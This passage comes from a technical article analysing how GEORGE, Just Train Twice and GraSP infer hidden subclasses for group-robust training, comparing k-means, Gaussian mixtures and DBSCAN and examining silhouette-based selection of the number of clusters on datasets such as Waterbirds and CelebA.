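The signed distance from the boundary is u plus the constant (b₁ − b₂)/‖w‖, which shifts every example equally and so doesn't affect the clustering. For an example of class 1 at signed distance s, the cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^(−‖w‖s)), which falls as s rises. Sorting the examples of a class by u is therefore the same as sorting them by loss.

In the worked example with four Gaussian clouds, in the limit of a very rare subclass, ERM gives the common positive centre a score of 5.66 and the rare one −1.41, so u easily separates the two subclasses. The boundary that is best for the worst subclass gives both centres a score of 2.91. The clouds are still more than eight units apart in the plane, but they coincide on the loss component. The loss component can reveal a subclass only if the first network does worse on it, and it merges any two subclasses with similar losses.

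Sohoni and colleagues used two UMAP dimensions for U-MNIST and ISIC, and the loss component alone for Waterbirds and CelebA, choosing by silhouette score. On Waterbirds, they report that the loss component was significantly better than UMAP in both silhouette score and final worst-subclass accuracy. Combining the UMAP coordinates and the loss component into one vector reduced performance. They do not explain why, but the scale of UMAP coordinates is arbitrary, so joining the two without rescaling may give either one too much influence.

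The choice of dataset fits what the loss component measures. Waterbirds and CelebA have the widest accuracy gaps. ERM's accuracy on the worst subclass is only 63.3% on Waterbirds and 40.3% on CelebA, compared with 93.9% on U-MNIST.

### Errors as a substitute for subclass labels

On Waterbirds and CelebA, then, GEORGE splits each class by how badly the first network classifies its examples. This makes it much less distinctive than "clustering a feature space" suggests. Just Train Twice, a method from 2021, skips the clustering. According to Garg and colleagues, it trains a network with ERM, stops early, collects the training examples that the network gets wrong, and trains a second network with more weight on those examples.

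Unlike Just Train Twice, GEORGE can put near misses in the same cluster as errors, uses group DRO to adjust each cluster's weight during training, and does not need subclass labels for the validation data. Its clusters on Waterbirds are much broader than a set of rare examples. In every run, one cluster contained at least 91% of the waterbirds on land, but the lower bound on their share of that cluster was only 19%. At those figures, the cluster would hold about 270 images, roughly a quarter of all the training waterbirds, and most of them would show birds on water.

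Garg and colleagues derive a formula for how well errors identify a minority. Let y be the class and a an attribute such as the background, both coded as 0 or 1. In the majority, a matches y, and this happens with probability ρ. Their assumption, which they call simplicity bias, is that the first network predicts a instead of y, except for a small share ε of cases. It then misclassifies a share ε of the majority and 1 − ε of the minority, and Bayes' rule gives

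P(minority | error) = (1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)]

With ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02 for Waterbirds, misclassified minority examples make up 0.98 × 0.05 = 4.9% of the data and misclassified majority examples make up 0.02 × 0.95 = 1.9%. The minority is 5% of the data but accounts for about 72% of the errors.

This result is sensitive to ε. The formula equals one half when ε = 1 − ρ, so with a 95% correlation, the minority makes up most of the errors only if the network departs from the shortcut less than 5% of the time. The proof also assumes that ε is the same in the majority and the minority, which does not follow from the stated assumption.

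Fully trained networks do not fit the assumption well. With ε = 0.02, accuracy on the minority would be 2%, far below the 63.3% that Sohoni and colleagues measured for ERM on the worst subclass of Waterbirds. The first stage of Garg and colleagues' own method comes closer, at 18.6%. On CelebA, a network that classified every woman as blond and every man as not blond would be right on only 55% of the training images, whereas ERM has an average test accuracy of 95.7%.

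Errors can still be informative when the assumption fails. For any subclass, its share of the errors divided by its share of the data equals its error rate divided by the average error rate. We can apply this to the ERM test results of Sohoni and colleagues, using the training proportions and taking the rare subclass in each dataset as the worst one:

| Dataset and subclass | Share of data | Error rate | Average error rate | Share of errors |
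|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, waterbirds on land | 1.2% | 36.7% | 2.7% | 16% |
| CelebA, blond men | 0.9% | 59.7% | 4.3% | 12% |
| U-MNIST, 8s | 0.5% | 6.1% | 1.3% | 2.5% |

The Waterbirds figure is lower than 72% partly because it leaves out the other minority, landbirds on water. In the first two rows, the rare subclass is about 14 times as common among the errors as in the data as a whole, but most errors still come from other examples. These are also test errors, whereas Just Train Twice collects training errors and stops training early so that some remain.

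Mislabelled images cause another problem, because a well-trained network's predictions on them will count as errors. In experiments with deliberately wrong labels, Sohoni and colleagues found that GEORGE worked well only when each class had fewer wrong labels than examples in its smallest subclass, and only after they discarded small clusters. They didn't run this test on Waterbirds because its smallest subclass is so rare.

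Garg and colleagues acknowledge that errors are least useful when the minority is easy to learn. Their method also sorts examples by whether the network classifies them correctly, and they use U-MNIST to illustrate the problem. The first network already classified many of the 8s correctly, so some of them ended up in the "easy" group. The "hard" group still captured 71% of the 8s in the test set, but it no longer corresponded cleanly to that digit. UMAP does not depend on errors in this way, so it can separate the 8s even if the network classifies nearly all of them correctly.

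## Clustering each class and how much the algorithm matters

GEORGE clusters the examples of each class separately. Each subclass belongs to exactly one class, so a cluster that mixed waterbirds with landbirds could not be a subclass, and the class labels already available prevent such mixing. Clustering the whole dataset at once may also just recover those labels, because ERM pushes the classes apart and the widest gap in the features often lies between two classes.

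However, images from different classes can have similar features when they share a prominent cue, such as the background in images of landbirds on water and waterbirds on water. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) point this out in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, where they match training images to a small reference set with known subclasses. They therefore forbid matches between classes, which splits the matching problem into a separate one for each class.

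### k-means

Write hᵢ for the features of example i after any reduction. Given a number of clusters k, k-means looks for k centres that minimize the total squared distance from each example to its nearest centre:

Σᵢ minⱼ ‖hᵢ − mⱼ‖²

K-means starts from k initial centres, assigns every example to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its examples, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. The total squared distance from examples to their centres never rises, but the algorithm can stop at a solution that is not the best one.

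K-means places the boundary between two clusters halfway between their centres, so it works best on round groups of similar width. *Leveraging Non-linear Dimension Reduction and Random Walk Co-occurrence for Node Embedding* (2026) describes heterogeneous clusters as a known weakness of k-means. The algorithm also works less well when groups differ in size, even if they have the same shape.

Suppose a class has a single feature and two Gaussian groups, both with standard deviation 1. The small group makes up a share p of the class, and its centre is at distance D from the centre of the large one. With k = 2, separating the groups correctly gives an average squared distance of about 1. The alternative is to cut the large group down the middle and add the small group to the nearer half, which gives about

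p + 0.36(1 − p) + [p(1 − p)/(1 + p)] (D − 0.80)²

When p is 5%, as for waterbirds on land, this wrong answer has the lower total until the groups are about 4.5 standard deviations apart. When p is 1.2%, as for the 8s in U-MNIST, it has the lower total until they are about 8.1 standard deviations apart, where they hardly overlap. More computing time or better starting points would not help, because the wrong split scores better on the objective being minimised.

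Sohoni and colleagues saw in plots that k-means and Gaussian mixtures often missed small clusters, even well-separated ones. Because these are often the rare subclasses that their method, GEORGE, is designed to find, they added overclustering, which splits the clusters further.

### Gaussian mixtures

A Gaussian mixture treats each example as a random draw from one of k Gaussian clouds. Cloud j has a share αⱼ of the examples, a mean μⱼ and a covariance matrix Sⱼ, which describes the cloud's width and direction. The usual way to fit these parameters is expectation-maximization (EM), which alternates between two steps.

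The E-step computes the probability that example i came from cloud j, where N is the Gaussian density:

rᵢⱼ = αⱼ N(hᵢ; μⱼ, Sⱼ) / Σₗ αₗ N(hᵢ; μₗ, Sₗ)

The M-step re-estimates each cloud, counting every example in proportion to its probability:

- αⱼ = (1/n) Σᵢ rᵢⱼ
- μⱼ = Σᵢ rᵢⱼ hᵢ / Σᵢ rᵢⱼ
- Sⱼ = Σᵢ rᵢⱼ (hᵢ − μⱼ)(hᵢ − μⱼ)ᵀ / Σᵢ rᵢⱼ

Here n is the number of examples in the class. Each round raises the likelihood of the data or leaves it unchanged, but EM can settle on a local optimum. GEORGE then puts each example in its most probable cloud.

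Mixture models can fit clusters that are long, tilted or of different widths, and clusters that hold unequal shares of the data. If two clusters of standard deviation 1 are four units apart and the smaller holds 5% of the points, the boundary lies about 0.74 units from the midpoint towards the smaller cluster, so the model wrongly assigns fewer of the larger cluster's points to the smaller one. k-means is the limiting case in which all clusters have equal shares and the same round shape, and their width shrinks towards zero.

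A mixture can therefore represent a small group beside a large one, but EM may take a long time to find it. Naim and Gildea (2012), in *Convergence of the EM Algorithm for Gaussian Mixtures with Unbalanced Mixing Coefficients*, generated points from two clouds with variance 6.25 and means of −5 and 5, four standard deviations apart. The smaller cloud had a 2.5% share of the points. After 100 rounds, EM estimated its share at 5.9%, its mean at −0.5 and its variance at 23. The fitted cloud had spread across the gap and included the edge of the larger cloud. With equal shares and the same overlap, EM was nearly correct after 12 rounds. With the 2.5% share but means of −10 and 10, it needed 23 rounds.

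In the slow case, EM usually reached the right solution eventually, so a fixed limit on the number of iterations can determine whether a rare subclass appears. But slow convergence does not explain why mixtures missed well-separated clusters in the GEORGE experiments, because EM converges quickly on such clusters. Poor initialization is a more likely reason, since many implementations start EM from a k-means solution, which may already have merged the small group into the large one. Too small a k would have the same effect.

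Mixtures also assume that each cluster is an ellipse. *Dissecting stellar populations with manifold learning I* (2025) rejects them for clustering UMAP maps, where structures come in many shapes and sizes, but GEORGE uses them this way on U-MNIST and ISIC. A curved group may need several ellipses to cover it, and GEORGE would then treat the pieces as separate subclasses. Sohoni and colleagues chose mixtures because these most often had the highest average silhouette score of the algorithms they tried, and because their theory assumes Gaussian subclasses. A conference reviewer of their paper called the clustering step "somewhat intricate" and could not tell how far the results depended on its details.

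### DBSCAN

DBSCAN defines clusters by density and needs a radius ε and a count m instead of a value for k. An example is a core point if at least m others lie within ε of it. The algorithm starts a cluster at any core point, adds all core points within ε, then the core points within ε of those, and so on. When it finds no more, it adds the remaining examples within ε of any core point in the cluster, then starts a new cluster from an unvisited core point. It labels examples that end up in no cluster as outliers.

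DBSCAN can find clusters of any shape as long as a chain of close neighbours runs through them, and it has no centres for a large group to draw away from a small one. But one radius has to suit every group. The waterbird class has 1,057 training images on water and 56 on land. If both groups had the same spread, the one on land would be about one-nineteenth as dense. A radius small enough to keep the groups apart might leave the rare one with no core points, and DBSCAN would label the whole subclass as outliers. If m is above 55, the 56 images on land cannot form a cluster of their own at any radius.

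*TaxCE* (2026), which groups customer feedback by topic, also notes that DBSCAN is sensitive to the radius. *TaxCE* got better results with HDBSCAN, a variant that uses many radii at once and so adapts to groups of different densities.

### How well GEORGE's clusters match the subclasses

Sohoni and colleagues compared each poorly performing subclass with the cluster that matched it best. Precision is the share of the cluster that belongs to the subclass, and recall is the share of the subclass that falls in the cluster. They repeated the first stage with different random seeds, five times on CelebA and ten times on the other datasets. The last column shows how often a cluster reached both the precision and the recall listed.

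| Dataset | Subclass | Share of its class | Precision | Recall | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land | 5% | 0.19 | 0.91 | 100% |
| Waterbirds | Landbirds on water | 5% | 0.33 | 0.93 | 100% |
| U-MNIST | Digit 8 | 1.2% | 0.54 | 0.74 | 80% |
| CelebA | Blond men | 6% | 0.14 | 0.88 | 100% |
| ISIC | Benign, no patch | 48% | 0.99 | 0.59 | 100% |
| ISIC | Benign, histopathology | 23% | 0.77 | 0.92 | 70% |

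A large cluster can easily have high recall, since a cluster containing the whole class would have a recall of 1. Precision therefore has to be compared with the subclass's share of its class. For the 8s, precision is about 45 times that share, which is very good for a group of 234 images, although two of the ten runs fell short of that result. For blond men, precision is little more than twice their share. Based on the figures in the table, their cluster would hold about 8,700 images, or 36% of the blond class.

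The low recall for benign lesions without a patch is harmless. GEORGE often split them into several clusters, and when Sohoni and colleagues merged those clusters, precision rose above 0.99 and recall above 0.97.

GEORGE's results are weakest on Waterbirds and CelebA, the two datasets where it clusters only the loss component. On a single coordinate, any of these algorithms does little more than choose where to cut, and GEORGE skips overclustering there because it produced strange splits. A different algorithm would probably not have helped much, because many blond women can't be distinguished from blond men on that coordinate. Switching to features from BiT did help.

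*Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference* (2024) describes a later method that finds minority groups without clustering. That method's recall was above 60% on nearly every dataset and above 80% on CelebA. GEORGE's recall is comparable, so its weakness is precision. Imprecise groups can still be useful. In *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise* (2024), methods that use group labels became less accurate on the worst group as more of those labels were wrong. On a dataset of coloured digits, they still beat methods that used only class labels with 20% of the group labels wrong.

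### GraSP: the same algorithms on features and on gradients

*Outlier-Robust Group Inference via Gradient Space Clustering* (Zeng, Greenewald and colleagues, 2022) tests most directly how much the algorithm matters. Its method, GraSP, represents each example by the gradient of its loss, which shows how the model's parameters should change to fit that example better. GraSP clusters these gradients within each class using DBSCAN, discards the outliers, and trains a second model with group DRO on the clusters.

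They measured agreement with the true subclasses by the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which counts pairs of examples. Let A be the number of pairs that share a true subclass, B the number that share a cluster, T the number that share both, and N the number of all pairs. Then

ARI = (T − AB/N) / ((A + B)/2 − AB/N)

The term AB/N is the value of T expected by chance, so a random clustering scores about 0 and a perfect one scores 1.

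The test used Waterbirds and an artificial dataset of 1,000 points in the plane. In the artificial data, each class has a majority made of four small clouds along a line and a minority of one cloud just beside that line. Zeng and colleagues gave k-means the correct number of groups, two per class.

| Dataset | Representation | k-means | DBSCAN, Euclidean distance | DBSCAN, cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
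| Waterbirds | Features | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| | Gradients | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Artificial | Features | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| | Gradients | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Artificial, 5% wrong labels | Features | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| | Gradients | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.69 |

On the Waterbirds features, the choice of algorithm makes the difference between partial success and complete failure. On the gradients it hardly matters.

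DBSCAN's ARI of 0 probably means that it found either one big cluster or nothing but outliers, since ARI is exactly 0 when every example in a class gets the same label. The radii that Zeng and colleagues list for their experiments run from 0.1 to 0.7, which is sensible for cosine distance, since it cannot exceed 2. But the Waterbirds features are 2,048 numbers from a ResNet-50, and Euclidean distances between such long vectors are usually much larger, typically about 64 for independent features of standard deviation 1. If the experiments used the same radii for Euclidean distance, most images may have had no neighbours. In that case, the result shows how badly DBSCAN fails with an unsuitable radius and is only weak evidence about density-based clustering in general.

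The features also differ from GEORGE's. They come from a network trained on ImageNet and never adapted to the bird task, and Zeng and colleagues did not reduce their dimensionality before running k-means and DBSCAN.

### Why gradients are easier to cluster

For logistic regression, the gradient has a simple form. The model predicts p = σ(s) with s = w·x + b, where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and the loss is

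ℓ = −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

The derivative of the loss with respect to p is (p − y)/(p(1 − p)), and the derivative of p with respect to s is p(1 − p). Their product is p − y. Since s changes by x when w changes and by 1 when b changes, the gradient is

∇ℓ = (p − y)(x, 1)

The gradient is the feature vector with a 1 added at the end, multiplied by the prediction error. The error is near zero when the model is confident and right, and close to 1 or −1 when it is confident and wrong, so the gradient ranges from near zero to about as long as the features. For a positive example, a prediction of 0.98 scales the features by 0.02, while a prediction of 0.10 scales them by 0.90.

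In the artificial data, the majority's four clouds lie far apart in the plane, so k-means tends to split the majority along its length. The gradients of the majority examples all shrink towards the origin, where the four clouds merge into one group, and those of the misclassified minority stay outside it. *GradTune* (Kenfack et al., 2025) likewise found that ordinarily trained models have larger gradients on minority examples.

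Within one class p − y always has the same sign, so its size changes the gradient's length but not its direction. Cosine distance compares only directions, so it would ignore this information in the raw gradients. GraSP keeps it by first subtracting the class's average gradient μ. An example with a gradient near zero then becomes roughly −μ, so all the well-classified examples point the same way.

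Gradients therefore combine the loss component with the features, and they share the loss component's main limitation. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that GraSP cannot find subgroups among examples that the model already classifies well. It would probably do poorly on the 8s in U-MNIST, because ERM gets most of them right.

Work in other fields also suggests that the representation matters more than the algorithm. *REFACTOR-VLA* (2026) compared k-means and HDBSCAN on embeddings of robot tasks, using a score that is 1 for perfect agreement with the true categories. Both scored about 0.86 when training had separated the categories well. Without that training, k-means scored 0.48 and HDBSCAN 0.18. On embeddings of scientific papers, *Triples and Knowledge-Infused Embeddings for Clustering and Classification of Scientific Documents* (2026) got nearly identical results from k-means and Gaussian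 mixtures, while HDBSCAN failed, probably because there were no clear gaps between clusters. Density-based methods sometimes outperform k-means, as in *Efficient Data Driven Mixture-of-Expert Extraction from Trained Networks* (2025), which used clustering to divide a vision model into specialized parts.

### Better clusters without better accuracy

Zeng and colleagues then trained models with group DRO on the clusters. For Waterbirds, they also tested GEORGE and EIIL, which searches for groups without clustering. "DBSCAN on features" uses cosine distance and is otherwise the same as GraSP.

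| Method | ARI | Worst-subclass accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | – | 60.8% | 96.7% |
| DBSCAN on features | 0.04 | 14.2% | 93.5% |
| EIIL | 0.01 | 69.2% | 96.5% |
| GEORGE | 0.28 | 75.2% | 96.1% |
| GraSP | 0.75 | 68.5% | 96.5% |
| Oracle group DRO | – | 86.7% | 92.7% |

Clustering the features with DBSCAN gave far worse results than not clustering at all, probably because DBSCAN labelled many of the rare birds as outliers, which the procedure then discarded. The second model would then have trained on data in which the background predicted the bird almost perfectly.

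GraSP had by far the best ARI, but GEORGE's accuracy on the worst subclass was almost seven points higher. GEORGE stayed ahead on accuracy even when Zeng and colleagues chose the settings using true subclass labels on the validation data. GraSP's ARI then rose to 0.81 and its accuracy to 72.7%, but GEORGE reached 80.5% with an ARI of only 0.32.

Part of the explanation is that ARI gives little weight to small groups. Of the 1,113 training waterbirds, 56 are on land. A clustering that isolates all 56 but splits the other 1,057 in half has an ARI of 0.16, while one that isolates 28 of the 56 and leaves the rest with the majority has an ARI of 0.64. The first is more useful for group DRO because it puts all the rare birds in their own group. GEORGE's clusters on Waterbirds are impure but contain nearly all of the rare birds, which may matter more than a clean partition.

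On the artificial data, GraSP reached 80.0% on the worst group, ahead of both ERM (66.7%) and the oracle (73.3%). These accuracies are all multiples of 1/15, which suggests that the worst group had 15 test points and that GraSP beat the oracle by one of them. On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, GraSP's ARI was 0.55 and GEORGE's was 0.20. But worst-group accuracy was 47.4% for GraSP, 47.1% for ERM and 46.3% for the oracle, so finding the groups more accurately made little difference there. The paper also reports accuracies for online comments and for a version of Waterbirds with added errors. Two of the methods each have the same accuracies, to four digits, on both datasets. This looks like a copying mistake, so neither set of accuracies is reliable.

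### Outliers and mislabelled examples

Corrupted images can resemble a rare subclass, since both are few in number and have a high loss. But a second model should give more weight to the rare subclass and ignore the corrupted images. Gradients can be used for either purpose. GradTune retrains a model's last layer on the examples with the largest gradients, while *Outlier Gradient Analysis* (Chhabra, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses outlying gradients to identify harmful training examples.

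The three clustering algorithms handle outliers differently. In k-means, a distant point pulls its cluster's centre towards itself, because the objective squares the distances. A Gaussian mixture may widen one of its Gaussians to cover the point or fit a narrow one to that point alone. Only DBSCAN can leave the point out of every cluster, which is why Zeng and colleagues chose it. They expect an outlier's gradient to differ from those of every subclass and every other outlier.

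This is reasonable for random corruption such as blurring, but wrong labels are less random. If 2% of the labels in Waterbirds were flipped, about 70 of the 3,498 landbirds on land would join the waterbird class, where only 55 correctly labelled waterbirds on land would remain. Both groups have the same background, and the model would classify most of each as landbirds. The mislabelled birds would then form their own cluster, or outnumber the real waterbirds in the cluster that GEORGE is meant to find.

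Zeng and colleagues flipped 2% of the Waterbirds labels and distorted another 3% of the images. They report that GraSP's ARI stayed at exactly 0.7453. That is hard to believe, since flipping a label moves an example into a different class, which changes the data being clustered. The artificial data provide better evidence of robustness. With 5% of the labels flipped, the ARI of k-means on gradients fell from 0.84 to 0.64, while that of DBSCAN with cosine distance stayed at 0.69.

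GEORGE's limit is that a class must have fewer wrong labels than its smallest subclass has examples. Within that limit, Sohoni and colleagues measured gains over ERM of 3 points in worst-subclass accuracy on the digits and 4 points in AUC on ISIC. The limit is strict when a subclass is rare. On CelebA, flipping 1% of the "not blond" labels would add about 1,385 mislabeled images to the blond class, as many as there are blond men. The researchers also discarded small clusters in these tests, which risks losing the small subclasses the method is meant to find.

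Even with perfect clusters, group DRO can perform poorly when class labels are wrong. Jo and colleagues gave it the true groups and flipped class labels at random. Its worst-subclass accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 90.6% with the original labels to 72.9% at 10% noise and 52.2% at 30%, because group DRO concentrates on high losses whatever their cause. Their method still reached 85.3% at 30% noise, but it needs a validation set with correct class and subclass labels. The method in *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) also relies on a small set of examples with known groups. It gave mislabelled minority examples almost no weight, and its accuracy fell only slightly when up to 40% of the labels outside that set were corrupted.

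Sohoni and colleagues suggest an easier safeguard that needs only a small set of examples with reliable class labels. A developer would assign these to the existing clusters, and a cluster made up mostly of labelling errors should receive very few of them. Without such a set, the developer can look at a few images from each cluster, which is much faster than checking the whole dataset.

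## Choosing the number of clusters

K-means and Gaussian mixtures require choosing the number of clusters, k, for each class. If k is too small, a rare subclass ends up in the same cluster as a common one. In U-MNIST, for example, the 8s make up 1.2% of their class. If one cluster held the whole class, getting every 8 wrong would lower the cluster's accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points, so training on the worst cluster would do little to improve accuracy on the 8s.

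If k is too large, the subclasses break into small fragments, and the accuracy measured on each fragment is noisy. The U-MNIST validation set has 12,000 digits, so 100 equal clusters in each of the two classes would have 60 digits each. If the network's true accuracy were 95% on every cluster, the worst of the 200 measured accuracies would typically be about 87% by chance. Sohoni and colleagues warn that too many clusters make worst-cluster accuracy unstable and too pessimistic.

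### The silhouette score

GEORGE chooses k with the silhouette score, which compares an example's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster. For example i, let a(i) be the average distance to the other members of its cluster. Then take the average distance from i to the members of each other cluster, and let b(i) be the smallest of these averages. The score is

s(i) = (b(i) − a(i)) / max(a(i), b(i))

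An example's silhouette score is close to 1 when the example is in a compact cluster far from the others, about 0 when it lies between two clusters, and negative when it is closer to another cluster than to its own.

We can group the points 0, 1, 2, 3, 9 and 10 on a line into two clusters, {0, 1, 2, 3} and {9, 10}, or split the larger cluster to get three, {0, 1}, {2, 3} and {9, 10}.

| Point | a, two clusters | b, two clusters | s, two clusters | a, three clusters | b, three clusters | s, three clusters |
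|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 9.5 | 0.79 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 1.33 | 8.5 | 0.84 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 7.5 | 0.82 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 6.5 | 0.69 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.60 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 7.5 | 0.87 | 1 | 6.5 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 8.5 | 0.88 | 1 | 7.5 | 0.87 |
| Average | | | 0.82 | | | 0.60 |

Adding a third cluster brings the points closer to their own clusters, but it puts a neighbouring cluster next to points 1 and 2. The average silhouette score falls from 0.82 to 0.60, so two clusters is the better choice by this measure.

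The silhouette score is undefined for a single cluster because b(i) requires a second one, so the search has to start at k = 2. The score therefore can't show that a class has no subclasses. In *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means*, Schubert (2022) tested it on artificial data without subclasses. Choosing k by the score gave three clusters for a single Gaussian cloud and four for evenly spread points.

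### Averaging per point or per cluster

The usual way to turn the individual scores into one number is to average over all points. The alternative is to average within each cluster and then average the cluster means, so that each cluster counts equally. The choice makes little difference in the example above, where the two-cluster solution scores 0.82 with the first method and 0.83 with the second, and the three-cluster solution scores 0.60 with both.

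Whether the silhouette is averaged per point or per cluster makes a large difference when one cluster is rare. Suppose a clustering separates the 56 training waterbirds on land from the 1,057 on water, and the birds on water have an average silhouette of 0.4. If the birds on land average 0.8, the score is 0.42 per point and 0.60 per cluster. If they average 0, meaning they barely form a cluster, the score is 0.38 per point and 0.20 per cluster. How well the rare group is separated would therefore have little effect on a search that averages per point.

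*Revisiting Silhouette Aggregation* (Pavlopoulos, Vardakas and Likas, 2024) compares two ways of averaging silhouette scores: over all points, or within each cluster and then across clusters. On four Gaussian clusters of 100 points each, two of which overlapped, both averages were 0.623. Adding 5,000 points to a distant cluster raised the per-point average by 41%, although the overlapping clusters were no better separated, while the per-cluster average stayed about the same. In another test, one cluster had 2,300 points and the other three had 100 each. The per-cluster average was highest at the correct k of 4, but the per-point average was highest at a different k.

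Part of this second result may come from how Pavlopoulos and colleagues sampled the points. Computing silhouettes requires the distance between every pair of points, about 9.6 billion distances for CelebA's "not blond" class alone, so people often use a sample. Pavlopoulos and colleagues drew 100 points uniformly for the per-point average but an equal number from each cluster for the per-cluster average. A uniform sample can miss rare groups. For example, a uniform sample of 100 digits from the upper class of U-MNIST would contain no 8s about 29% of the time.

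Neither average was reliable on real data. Across eight datasets with known categories, the per-cluster average gave the correct number in two and the per-point average in one. Both were wrong on the most unbalanced dataset, where the smallest category was 3% the size of the largest, close to the 5% ratio between waterbirds on land and on water.

However, *An upper bound on the silhouette evaluation metric for clustering* (2025) warns that averaging per cluster can favour a solution with a few tiny outlier clusters and hide poor structure in the rest of the data. This matters for GEORGE because a handful of corrupted images can form such a cluster. *Composite Silhouette* (2026) clusters many random subsamples, combines the two averages in each using weights based on how far they disagree, and then averages the results. It was the only criterion in the comparison to find the true number of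 clusters in all sixteen datasets. To help with hidden subclasses, the subsamples would still have to be large enough to contain the rare one.

### GEORGE's search and overclustering

For each class, GEORGE fits a clustering for every k from 2 to 10 and keeps the one with the highest silhouette score, averaged per cluster. If the features have more than one dimension, it then overclusters by splitting each of these clusters into five sub-clusters. It keeps a sub-cluster only if it exceeds a minimum size and its points have a higher average silhouette score than they had in the original clustering. The points of rejected sub-clusters stay in their original cluster.

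Adding the points 50 and 51 to the earlier example shows why this second step is useful. The points now form three natural groups: {0, 1, 2, 3}, {9, 10} and {50, 51}. But the silhouette score, averaged per cluster, is 0.93 for the two clusters {0, 1, 2, 3, 9, 10} and {50, 51}, and only 0.88 for the three groups. The gap between 10 and 50 is so wide that it outweighs the gap between 3 and 9, so the search keeps {9, 10} in the same cluster as {0, 1, 2, 3}.

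The next step is to split the larger cluster, here into two parts instead of five to keep the arithmetic short. The average silhouette of points 9 and 10 rises from 0.84 in the original clustering to 0.87 as their own cluster, so GEORGE would accept them as a new cluster. The average for points 0 to 3 falls from 0.91 to 0.79, so GEORGE would reject them as a new cluster and leave them where they were. The result is the three natural groups, even though the three-cluster solution was not chosen in the first search. GEORGE evaluates each sub-cluster using only its own points, so it can accept a small group even if doing so doesn't raise the score of the whole clustering.

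Sohoni and colleagues chose the factor of five by looking at plots, without using the true subclasses. The minimum cluster size prevents tiny clusters from making group DRO unstable, but it also limits how rare a subclass the method can find. They describe this minimum only as small. On Waterbirds, a minimum above 56 would rule out a pure cluster of waterbirds on land.

GEORGE skips the splitting step on one-dimensional features, such as those used for Waterbirds and CelebA, because it produced strange splits. These probably arose because an accepted sub-cluster can come from the middle of an interval, which leaves the original cluster in two separate pieces. Without splitting, GEORGE uses between 2 and 10 clusters per class on these two datasets, whereas splitting could produce up to 50.

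### Fixed numbers of clusters on U-MNIST

Sohoni and colleagues also skipped the search and gave GEORGE a fixed k on U-MNIST, where each class has five true subclasses.

| Clusters per class | Worst-subclass accuracy |
|---|---|
| ERM, no clusters | 93.9% |
| 2 | 95.0% |
| 5 | 96.3% |
| 10 | 95.9% |
| 25 | 94.4% |
| 100 | 90.8% |
| Chosen automatically | 95.7% |

Accuracy was highest when k matched the true number of subclasses, and using twice that number lowered it by only 0.4 points. Every choice of k from 2 to 25 beat ERM. With 100 clusters, accuracy was 3.1 points below ERM, so a bad enough choice of k is worse than not clustering.

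The automatic search did slightly worse than a fixed k of 5 or 10. The difference is too small to mean much, since the 95% confidence interval for the automatic result is ±0.6 points and the paper gives no intervals for the fixed values. The search also takes longer. For CelebA with BiT features, fixing k would have cut the clustering stage from 46 minutes to less than 7.

The experiment shows that fragmentation can undo the method's benefit and that the useful range of k can be wide, but it does not show where that range lies on other data. Handwritten digits form unusually distinct groups, and the developer of a real system would not know that there were five. ERM also already reached 93.9%, and clustering added at most 2.4 points. Sohoni and colleagues report similar trends on the other datasets but give no figures.

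### Compact clusters are not always useful ones

The silhouette score measures how compact and well separated the clusters are. It does not measure whether they match real subclasses or whether the network does badly on any of them. On ISIC, GEORGE's clusters often subdivided the benign images with patches by patch colour. Such clusters can be compact, but all of these images are easy to classify. A difficult subclass may be spread out or touch an easier one, and so get a low score.

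The silhouette score failed most clearly on the pretrained BiT features. Their clusters scored much lower than the task network's on every dataset, including CelebA, where the BiT features worked far better. GEORGE uses the silhouette score to choose the representation as well as k, so it would have rejected the best features for CelebA. Sohoni and colleagues acknowledge this and call for a better criterion.

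The number of dimensions alone could explain much of this. In the earlier example, two equal groups are six standard deviations apart on one of 2,048 independent features. The average distance is about 64.0 within a group and 64.3 between the groups, so the correct clustering has a silhouette of only about 0.004. If a single feature's values are instead spread evenly over an interval, with no groups, splitting the interval in half gives a silhouette of 0.63. On CelebA, Sohoni and colleagues clustered BiT's features in all 2,048 dimensions but reduced the task network's features to one dimension, which gave the task network a large advantage. With real, correlated features, the effect would be smaller but in the same direction.

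Wang and Ye (2024) show in *Deep Clustering Evaluation* that under certain conditions the silhouette tends to zero as the number of dimensions grows. They also prove that even if a score ranks clusterings correctly within each of two feature spaces, it can rank two clusterings wrongly when each is scored in a different space. For example, a network that pushes its clusters far apart but puts some examples near the boundary in the wrong cluster could score higher than one that separates them less widely and makes no mistakes.

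This objection also applies to GEORGE's choice between UMAP and the loss component, because it compares silhouette scores computed in two dimensions with scores computed in one. On Waterbirds, the representation with the higher silhouette score also gave the better final accuracy, but one correct choice is weak support for the rule. The search over k is more reliable because all its clusterings use the same features.

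Wang and Ye propose scoring every clustering in every feature space, finding the spaces that broadly agree on the ranking, and combining the scores from those spaces. In their experiments, this matched the true labels better than scoring each clustering only in its own space. The method would be harder to use for choosing between BiT and the task network, because if the two spaces disagree, nothing indicates which one to trust. Agreement can also mislead if most of the available features miss the same rare subclass.

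### Other ways to choose k

Schubert compared many rules for choosing the number of clusters, k, using k-means on two-dimensional toy data. In the searches behind the results below, k could go up to 100 for the data with 25 groups and up to 25 for the rest.

| Rule | 3 separate groups | 3 overlapping groups | 25 groups | Evenly spread points | One Gaussian cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouette | 3 | 3 | 21 | 4 | 3 |
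| Variance ratio | 3 | 3 | 25 | 20 | 4 |
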